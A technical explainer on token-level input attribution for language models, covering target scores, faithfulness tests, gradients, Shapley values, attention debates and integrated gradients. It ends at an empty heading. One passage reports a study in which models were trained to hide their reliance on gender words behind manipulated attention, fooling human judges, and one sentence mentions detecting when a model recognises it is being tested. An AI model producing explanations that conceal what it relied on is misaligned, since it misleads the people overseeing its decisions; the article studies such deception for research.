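# The reliability of input attribution for text tokens

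## What token attribution is and what makes it faithful

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine learning model. Each method gives every part of the input a score for its influence on that output. For text, the parts are usually words or pieces of words, and people usually view the scores as a heat map, with the high-scoring words of the prompt in a stronger colour. Developers use these maps to find out why a model produced a particular word, or whether it relies on something it should not, such as a person's gender. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpretability, explains that attribution concerns which parts of the input a model used, not how the model processed them.

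Attribution methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to a sentence from a film review that BERT, an early language model, had to classify as positive or negative. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with positive or negative reviews could not have told whether this example supported the suspicion. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since methods can define importance differently, but most designers claim that their method finds the words that mattered most for the prediction.

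### From text to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, give the example of a sentence that begins "My grandpa went to Himalayas". The tokenizer keeps "went" whole but splits "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". An attribution method then scores "Himal" and "ayas" separately, so someone has to decide how to score the whole word. Amara and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of the pieces or using a method that treats them as one unit from the start.

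The model next looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. Everything after that is arithmetic on these vectors.

Most current language models are decoder-only, which means that the computation at each position can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. At the end of the text so far, the model produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post, therefore describes a language model as just a classifier, with about 200,000 classes in the case of GPT-5. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

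p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u))

Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

The system then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. With random draws, the same prompt can lead to different answers, each with its own explanation, so researchers usually fix one answer and explain that one.

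### Choosing the target score

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target score. The researcher has to choose this score because the model produces a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. It may be one token's logit, its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. For longer answers, *DeltaTrace* (2026), a recent attribution method, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a chosen stretch of the answer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use only the logit of the first answer token. This is simpler, but the first token may not distinguish the answer from others. If the answer is "New Delhi" and the first token is "New", the scores explain a token that could also begin "New York".

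The ranking of prompt tokens can change substantially depending on whether attribution is computed for the output token's logit, log-probability or probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the three targets on the same prompts and output tokens, using OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 questions from a public question-answering set. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity over a series of intermediate inputs. The rankings had a correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Only about half of the five top-ranked tokens stayed the same from one target to another.

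Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a prompt token that raises every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount changes the answer's logit but not its probability. Using probability instead of log-probability also affects attribution, because it multiplies the sensitivity at each intermediate input by the answer's probability there. This gives more weight to inputs on which the answer is already likely.

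Nguyen concludes that an attribution score has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the target, which tokens can receive a score and what stays fixed. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." When it produces "noir", its input consists of the English prompt and the three French words it has already written. If all of these can receive a score, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words do much to determine what can come next. If the French words stay in the input but only the prompt tokens can receive a score, the credit goes to "black". Both sets of scores can be correct, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the second.

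A similar problem arises within the prompt. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This makes sense because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well, so the score doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking".

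Their remedy is a contrastive target: the score of the token the model produced minus the score of an alternative, which they call the foil. With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it goes to "stop". If the scores are logits, the contrastive target is

ℓ(barking) − ℓ(crying) = log [ p(barking) / p(crying) ]

because softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. Whatever helps both words equally drops out. "Why this answer?" and "why this answer rather than that one?" are thus different questions with different target scores, and people tend to ask the contrastive one. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) cites work in philosophy and cognitive science on this point, and illustrates it with a reading test in which the answer is "by train" and not "on foot" because the text mentions a train station.

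Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Here the word "teenagers" determines which is correct. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the deciding words better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. However, the deciding words were identified by the rules of grammar, and the models may have used something else.

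### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution method returns one attribution score per token. If the scores are signed, a positive score usually marks a token that raised the target score, and a negative one marks a token that lowered it. The scores are faithful to the extent that they match what the model actually relied on, and plausible to the extent that they match what a person would have highlighted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers repeatedly conflated the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

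Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced such explanations on purpose. They trained models to classify short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed some of the exceptions to make gender a useful clue. Accuracy was 96.4% with words like "she" and "Ms." in the text and 93.8% without them. The researchers used attention weights as attribution scores. These weights are numbers inside the model that set how much each token contributes to a weighted sum, and many people at the time read them as explanations. The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty for attention on gender words. In one model, the share of attention on those words fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model evidently still benefited from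 them. In the biography of a "Ms. X" who "practices medicine in Memphis", "Ms." was no longer highlighted.

Pruthi and colleagues showed the highlights to human judges. The judges thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They had no way to tell from the highlights that the attention had been manipulated. Ordinary models are not trained this way, so the experiment does not show how often their attention misleads.

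Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even better human judges could not assess faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and need no explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write out the correct attribution scores in advance. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot the model's mistakes but would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

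Nobody has a list of the tokens a model really used, so every test of faithfulness needs a substitute for one. This has not changed with newer models. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the substitutes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They asked researchers to instead measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

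### Why text is harder to test than images

The obvious substitute is to change a token and see whether the target score moves. In an image, a tester can dim a pixel by 1% and still have a picture of the same thing. Words don't allow such small changes. A tester can delete "dog", swap it for "cat" or cover it with a special symbol, but each of these produces a different text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another option, which is to keep the position but leave open which token stands there. A tester can also shrink each number in a token's embedding by 1%, but the resulting vector generally belongs to no token. Nguyen notes this difficulty for methods that move in a straight line from one embedding to another.

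Changes of this kind easily produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the symbol MASK. Every altered input is then just MASK, which never occurred in the training examples. The model's output for MASK depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of the weights, and the measured importance of every word depends on that output.

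Critics of deletion usually argue that when the target score falls, one cannot tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused it. Hase and colleagues disagree. They say the cause is clear for a single trained model, since the tester replaced some tokens and the prediction changed. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on strange inputs it partly reflects random seeds and design choices. They propose adding texts with most tokens removed to the training data, so that such texts are no longer strange. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but only someone who can train the model can use this method.

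### Substitutes for the missing list

Researchers have four main ways to test attributions without a list of the tokens the model actually used. The first is to plant a rule. Bastings and colleagues added training examples in which invented tokens decide the label, then looked for those tokens at the top of the ranking. The second is to delete the highlighted tokens, or everything except them, and run the model again. The third is to rewrite the text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) does this for decoder-only models because they learn from running text, so text with holes in it is out-of-distribution for them. The fourth is to build prompts with a known answer location, like the needle-in-a-haystack prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

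Sun and colleagues use prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, which makes it more informative to know where the answer appears in the prompt. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, so a model that answers "Ankara" is very unlikely to have got it from memory.

Each of these substitutes relies on assumptions. With deletion, the verdict on a method can depend on how the tester removes the tokens, as *ICE* (2026) reports after comparing several ways. With a known location, the tester may mistake a fact about the prompt for a fact about the model. *XU-RS* (2026) illustrates this risk with a single invented medical question, in which eight tokens state a test result that decides between two plausible answers. These tokens received about 2% of the total attribution when the baseline, the reference input that stands for missing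 information, came from training prompts. They received about 53% when the baseline was the same question without the test result. The larger figure is weak evidence that the method succeeded, because that baseline forces a score of zero on every token whose embedding is the same in both versions, leaving few other tokens that could receive attribution. The researchers also knew that the test result mattered only from how the question was constructed, and had no evidence that the model relied on it.

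## How the main methods score a token

Attribution methods get their scores in two main ways. Some change the prompt, run the model again and compare target scores. This works on any model whose target score is available. Others use numbers from inside the model, such as gradients or attention weights, so they need access to its parameters. In the formulas below, f(x) is the target score on prompt x, T is the number of tokens in the prompt, and e(i) is the embedding of token i.

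### Gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number in a token's embedding, it gives the rate at which the target score changes when that number changes slightly. The simplest gradient method treats the list as a vector and takes its length, or norm:

score(i) = ‖∂f/∂e(i)‖

In the gradient-norm method, a token scores high if tiny changes to its embedding would change the target score a lot. The norm is never negative, so it does not distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it.

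Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

score(i) = e(i) · ∂f/∂e(i)

This signed score estimates how far the target score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stay the same as it shrinks.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the target score is the probability of one of two possible answers, its logit is 10 higher than the other's, and a single word is responsible for the whole lead. The probability is 0.99995, and the curve is so flat at that point that gradient times input predicts a fall of about 0.0005 if the word is removed. In fact, the probability would fall to 0.5. Using the difference in logits as the target score would solve the problem in this example, but similar flat regions occur inside the network. Integrated gradients was a response to this problem and averages slopes along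 a path.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. Then they kept those tokens and zeroed the others. A good ranking gives a low probability in the first test and a high one in the second, so their summary score is the second result minus the first. Plain gradients scored worse than a random ranking on questions about a passage (−3.3 against 1.8) and on film reviews (0.1 against 1.5). Gradient times input scored 29.2 on the passage questions but was barely better than random on the reviews and on short factual sentences.

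### Removing tokens

Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

"Without" can mean deletion, masking or replacement. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it tests each token only with all the others present.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many random combinations of tokens and fits a linear formula to the results. For each altered text z, let z(i) be 1 if token i is still there and 0 if not. LIME then finds the numbers b and w(i) that minimise

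Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − b − Σ w(i) z(i) ]²

The outer sum runs over the altered texts, and π(z) gives more weight to those closer to the original. The fitted w(i) are the attribution scores. They vary with the random sample and the choice of π. A linear formula also cannot represent how words change each other's effect.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with no tokens and adding them one by one in random order, each in its original place. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the target score when it joins, over all possible orders:

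φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every subset of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the first bracket is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. The values add up to the target score on the full prompt minus the target score on the empty one. Calculating them exactly requires the target score for every subset of the prompt's tokens, which means more than a million texts for a 20-token prompt.

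KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It uses the same regression as LIME but requires the formula to be exact for the full and the empty prompt, and weights every other text by

π(z) = (T − 1) / [ C(T, k) · k · (T − k) ]

where k is the number of tokens kept and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With all subsets included, these weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the practical cost at a couple of hundred model calls or more for one output token. Treating a phrase as a single unit reduces the number of things to switch on and off. Explaining a whole answer multiplies the work, since a six-token answer to an eight-token prompt has 48 scores.

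Some closed models return text but no probabilities. TokenSHAP works with these models by running them on random subsets of the prompt and measuring how similar each response is to the response to the full prompt. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its share of that similarity, and it depends on how the tester measures similarity. A measure based on shared words would treat "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as nearly the same answer.

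### Two examples by hand

Let the target score for "positive" on the text "not good film" be

f = 2g − 3ng

where n is 1 if "not" is present and g is 1 if "good" is present. The target score is 0 for "film", 2 for "good film", 0 for "not film" and −1 for "not good film".

Removing "not" raises the target score from −1 to 2, so occlusion gives "not" a score of −3. Removing "good" instead raises it to 0, so "good" gets −1. Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which "not" and "good" can be added. If "not" comes first, it adds 0, and "good" then adds −1. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then adds −3. The averages are −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". "Film" gets 0 from both methods.

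The two methods give "good" scores of opposite sign, and both scores are correct by their own definitions. Occlusion measures the effect of "good" in this sentence, where "not" negates it. The Shapley value averages that effect with the one "good" would have if "not" were absent. Deleting "good" from the full sentence raises the target score, as occlusion predicts, but this test favours occlusion because it repeats the occlusion calculation.

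LIME can match either. If it weights all four texts equally, its coefficients are −1.5 and +0.5. If it gives almost no weight to the text with both words removed, they approach −3 and −1. So the choice of π, which users rarely see, can flip the sign of a word's coefficient.

The second example is a review with two words, "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough for a positive verdict:

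f = max(a, b)

Suppose the target score f is 1 if at least one of two words is present and 0 if both are removed. Occlusion removes one word at a time, which leaves f at 1, so both words get 0. The Shapley calculation averages over the orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises f by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word gets 0.5. This is more useful than two zeros, but it does not show that the words are redundant, because two words that each independently contributed half of the target score would also get 0.5 each.

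### Following information through the model

Attention weights are available from a single run. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every position. The weight that position i puts on position j is

a(i, j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(i)·k(m) / √d )

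where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all positions m that i can draw on. The head then outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by a(i, j). The simplest attribution takes the weights at the last position and averages them over the heads of one layer.

Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. After the first layer, the vector at each position also mixes information from several tokens, so attention to the fifth position is no longer attention to the fifth token alone.

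Attention rollout addresses the mixing by multiplying the weights through the layers. If A(l) is the table of weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

R = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1), with Â(l) = ½ A(l) + ½ I

The identity matrix stands for the part of each vector that bypasses attention. The last row of R gives the attribution scores. Rollout still ignores the value vectors and everything the model computes outside attention. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, it did worse than random on short factual sentences, scoring 2.5 against 8.6 for random.

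Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the target score. At each layer, it divides the relevance R(k) of every unit k among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

R(j) = Σ [ c(j, k) / Σ c(j′, k) ] · R(k)

Here c(j, k) is the activation of unit j times its connection weight to k, the outer sum runs over k, and the inner one runs over all units j′ that feed into k. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches its embedding. The rule suits simple layers, but attention multiplies activations by each other, so each architecture needs further rules. These may be worth the effort. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) ran a deletion test on film reviews with BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, in which lower scores are better. LRP averaged 0.041, Shapley values 0.032 and gradients 0.537.

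Layer-wise Target Propagation, a recent relative of LRP, starts with the vector that raises the target token's logit and carries it back to the embeddings through a simplified, linear version of the network. It had the best summary score on all three of its designers' datasets, with 74.8 on the passages, compared with 61.6 for integrated gradients.

AT2, published in 2025, learns how much to trust each attention head. Its designers first remove random parts of many prompts and record how the target score changes. They then fit one coefficient θ(h) per head so that the weighted attention predicts those changes:

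score(i) = Σ θ(h) · a(h, i)

where a(h, i) is the attention that head h pays to token i from the answer being explained. After training, a new prompt needs no removals. The coefficients belong to one model, though, and they may work less well on prompts unlike those in training. They also inherit any distortion in the removals they were trained to predict.

| Method | Model runs for one explanation | Access needed |
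|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | One forward and one backward | Weights |
| Occlusion | T + 1 | Target score |
| LIME | One per sampled text, often hundreds or more | Target score |
| Shapley values | 2^T exactly, a couple of hundred or more by sampling | Target score (only the response text for TokenSHAP) |
| Attention weights, rollout | One forward | Weights |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward | Weights, and rules for the architecture |
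| AT2 | One forward, after training on many altered prompts | Weights |

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about attribution for text concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and were common before transformers replaced them. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

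Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In a recurrent network tested on film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving each word out. On posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were around 0.1. In a simpler model that processed every word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews was about 0.65. The recurrent network's correlation was likely lower because it had already blended neighbouring words before it applied attention.

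Jain and Wallace tested whether changing only a model's attention weights would change its prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" was misleading, since an equally good one highlighted "was".

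Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement but not their argument from alternative weights. No trained model had produced those weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached attention from the network that computes it and searched for new values separately for each text. An average film review had 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so it was unsurprising that many weightings gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

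In its first experiment, "Attention is not not Explanation" forced the attention weights to be equal for all words. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned weights made little difference on this task, so it proves little that shuffling them has no effect. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

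They then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention moved less than in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of the model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter for the task. On hospital records of anaemia patients, however, the two sets of trained weights scored almost the same, at 0.931 and 0.932.

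This experiment is weaker evidence for attention than it may seem. A word can be useful for a task without a particular model relying on it, and Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to shift attention away from gender words while it kept benefiting from them. But alternative attention patterns may be hard to find outside classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of adversarial training failed to produce clearly different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

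Current transformers have many heads in each of their dozens of layers, so neither side's results apply to them directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few decisive heads could still have behaved differently.

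Two recent comparisons got opposite results for last-layer attention on short factual sentences such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". Jantsch and colleagues ranked it second of ten methods, with a score of 19.6, against 14.6 for integrated gradients and 8.6 for a random ranking. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) found it slightly worse than random on average over six models.

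The tests differ in how they remove information. Jantsch and colleagues zeroed whole tokens in order of rank. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used a soft test, which randomly blanks out part of every token's embedding. How much it blanks out depends on the token's score, so the test is sensitive to the size of the scores as well as their order. Transformers often put a lot of attention on the first token, regardless of what it is, which could distort such a test. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, from their test. This may explain part of the disagreement, but neither team tested it.

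### Why adding up scores can mislead

People tend to read attribution scores as amounts that add up. LIME fits such a sum explicitly, as an additive surrogate, which is a simple formula that stands in for the model:

f(x) ≈ b + Σ w(i)

Leemann and colleagues argue that sums of this kind describe transformers poorly. Their proof uses a text that repeats one word. Suppose that "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 and b is 0. An additive formula gives 1.5 for one "perfect", 3 for two and 4.5 for three. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to 1, so an attention head outputs an average of value vectors. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are. Every later layer therefore receives the same input, and the output doesn't change with the number of repetitions. The only transformers that can match an additive formula are those whose output is constant or depends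 on the first token alone.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position, which could in principle let a transformer count repetitions. The researchers therefore trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, on artificial texts whose labels depended on a weighted sum over a vocabulary of ten words. When they repeated "perfect", the models' output stayed almost constant. Simple networks without attention learned the sum fairly well.

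As an alternative they propose SLALOM, a surrogate that gives every token a value v and an importance s:

f(x) = Σ α(i) v(i), with α(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

In SLALOM, a token's value is the target score when the token stands alone, and its importance determines how much that value counts next to other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

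SLALOM can model words that compete for weight, but not a word that reverses the effect of another. Its output is a weighted average of the token values, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. In "not good film", "not" and "film" have a value of 0 and "good" has a value of 2, so no choice of importance can produce the full text's score of −1.

Single scores can still be useful for ranking tokens despite this argument. On Leemann and colleagues' own deletion test, Shapley values tied with the best version of SLALOM at 0.032. The proof also concerns formulas that hold for every possible text, whereas LIME only needs a formula that fits altered versions of a single prompt. The risk is greatest when someone adds two tokens' scores to predict the effect of removing both.

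### Three methods from 2025 and 2026

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine several of these ideas for decoder-only models:

score(i) = M(i) · [ β S(i) + γ I(i) ]

M(i) is the token's share of the attention that flows to the target token's position, as in rollout, but weighted by the size of the value vectors. S(i) measures curvature, the rate at which the slopes change, and can be large where the slopes are close to zero. I(i) measures how much masking the token shifts the whole next-token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after masking. The designers set β and γ to 0.5.

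All three parts are zero or positive, so a HETA score cannot show whether a token made the output more or less likely. The masking part also responds to any change in the distribution, including one that only moves probability among unlikely tokens. The reported running time for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, is 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on one GPU. That seems too short for the procedure described, which masks each token in turn and so needs about half a million runs of the model for the masking alone.

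Pramanik and colleagues claim that HETA outperforms ReAgent by a very large margin on one test and a small margin on another. ReAgent replaces a token with plausible alternatives and measures the effect. On GPT-J and a set of prompts with distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 and ReAgent 1.7 on a soft test of comprehensiveness, which measures how much the target score falls when the important tokens lose information. With ordinary deletion on the same model and prompts, HETA scored 0.60 and ReAgent 0.57.

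The designers also mixed a story with a science passage that contained the answer, and measured the share of attribution on the relevant science words minus the share on the story. The reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, which is hard to interpret because the shares sum to one, so the difference cannot exceed 1. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words. The same is true of the test in *DMDINTEL*, where Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) judged their own method by its agreement with word rankings from GPT-4.1.

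Noiser, the method of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, adds random noise to embeddings and limits how much. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, k, and adds that much noise to each token in turn:

score(i) = p(x) − p(x with noise k on token i)

where p is the probability of the original prediction. The search alone takes ten steps per token, or about 200 runs for a prompt of 20 tokens. It needs access to the embeddings but not to gradients. The limit is meant to keep the altered input from becoming out-of-distribution. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of that, since a noisy embedding still belongs to no token.

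Noiser had the highest average on all three datasets in the soft test, which combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On the short factual sentences, it scored 1.81, and gradient times input came second with 0.59. On the prompts with distracting sentences, Noiser scored 5.07 and occlusion scored 3.01. The comparison on these prompts needs checking, because eight of the nine older methods each had the same results, to four decimals, for two Gemma models of different sizes. The soft test may also favour Noiser over methods that delete whole tokens, because it disturbs embeddings much as Noiser does.

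*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* changes what it means to remove a token. Its score for token i is

A(i) = log [ P(r | x) / P(r | x with token i unknown) ]

where r is the response. The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could stand in that position:

P(r | x with token i unknown) = Σ P(r | x with u in place of i) · B(u)

B(u) is the probability of token u in that position given the rest of the prompt, calculated from the model's own next-token probabilities with Bayes' rule. In "not good film", this method compares "not" with a mixture of words such as "very" and "really", each weighted by B(u), whereas occlusion compares it with no word at all. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown.

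The method has no settings to tune and needs only log-probabilities, but it takes an extremely large amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, a prompt of 20 tokens takes a million evaluations. The researchers tried it on seven prompts and on models with fewer than two billion parameters. On six of the models, they compared it with five other methods, including LIME, occlusion and gradient times input, using four measures of faithfulness. They report that it was better than or close to the others in most cases. Their deletion test replaced tokens instead of cutting them out, which is close to how the method itself removes tokens. Restricting the sum to the most probable replacements would probably reduce the computation greatly, but they left that to future work.

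## Integrated gradients moved from images to text

Gradient times input fails when the target score has levelled off, as with the word that gave an answer a 10-point logit lead. The score changes steeply only between the prompt without the word and the full prompt. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore proposed averaging the slopes along the whole path between the two. They called the method integrated gradients and tried it on images, text and molecules. Researchers still use it on current language models, for example to look for the words that lead a model to recognise that it is being tested.

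### The average slope along a path

The method needs a baseline x′, such as a black picture. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and collects the slopes on the way. If e′(i) is the baseline embedding of token i, then

score(i) = (e(i) − e′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e(i) dα, with the slopes taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If the baseline is zero and we use only the slopes at α = 1, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

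The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove it, let h(α) be the target score at point α on the path. By the chain rule,

dh/dα = Σ (e(i) − e′(i)) · ∂f/∂e(i)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The same argument works for curved paths. In the example of the 10-point lead, only one word matters, so its score is the whole difference in probability, 0.49995.

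Completeness only makes sense relative to a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always returns the same number, say 5. No feature influences the output, so every score should be 0. But without a baseline to subtract, completeness would require the scores to add up to 5.

For example, the text "not good film" can be scored with f = 2g − 3ng, where n stands for "not" and g for "good". Both variables run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real words, so both equal α on the straight line. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5, and the slope for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5. These averages are the attribution scores. They add up to −1, the change in f from the baseline to the real words, and here they equal the Shapley values.

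Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5. They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

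In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

score(i) ≈ (e(i) − e′(i)) · (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂e(i), with the slopes taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

With ten points, "good" gets 0.35 and "not" gets −1.65, for a total of −1.3. With 100 points, the total is −1.03. The error in this example is 3/m. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also measured an error that shrank in proportion to 1/m, for a variant of the method on 100 synthetic features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add points if the two do not match.

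A good match shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the scores are faithful. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) explained a BERT model's predictions on sentences from film reviews. Increasing the number of points from 50 to 250 cut the average error from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness, measured here on the top 20% of words, barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method mainly from axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have, because they had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the input. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it because its scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan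 and colleagues also proved that among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, cautions that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Halfway to a word

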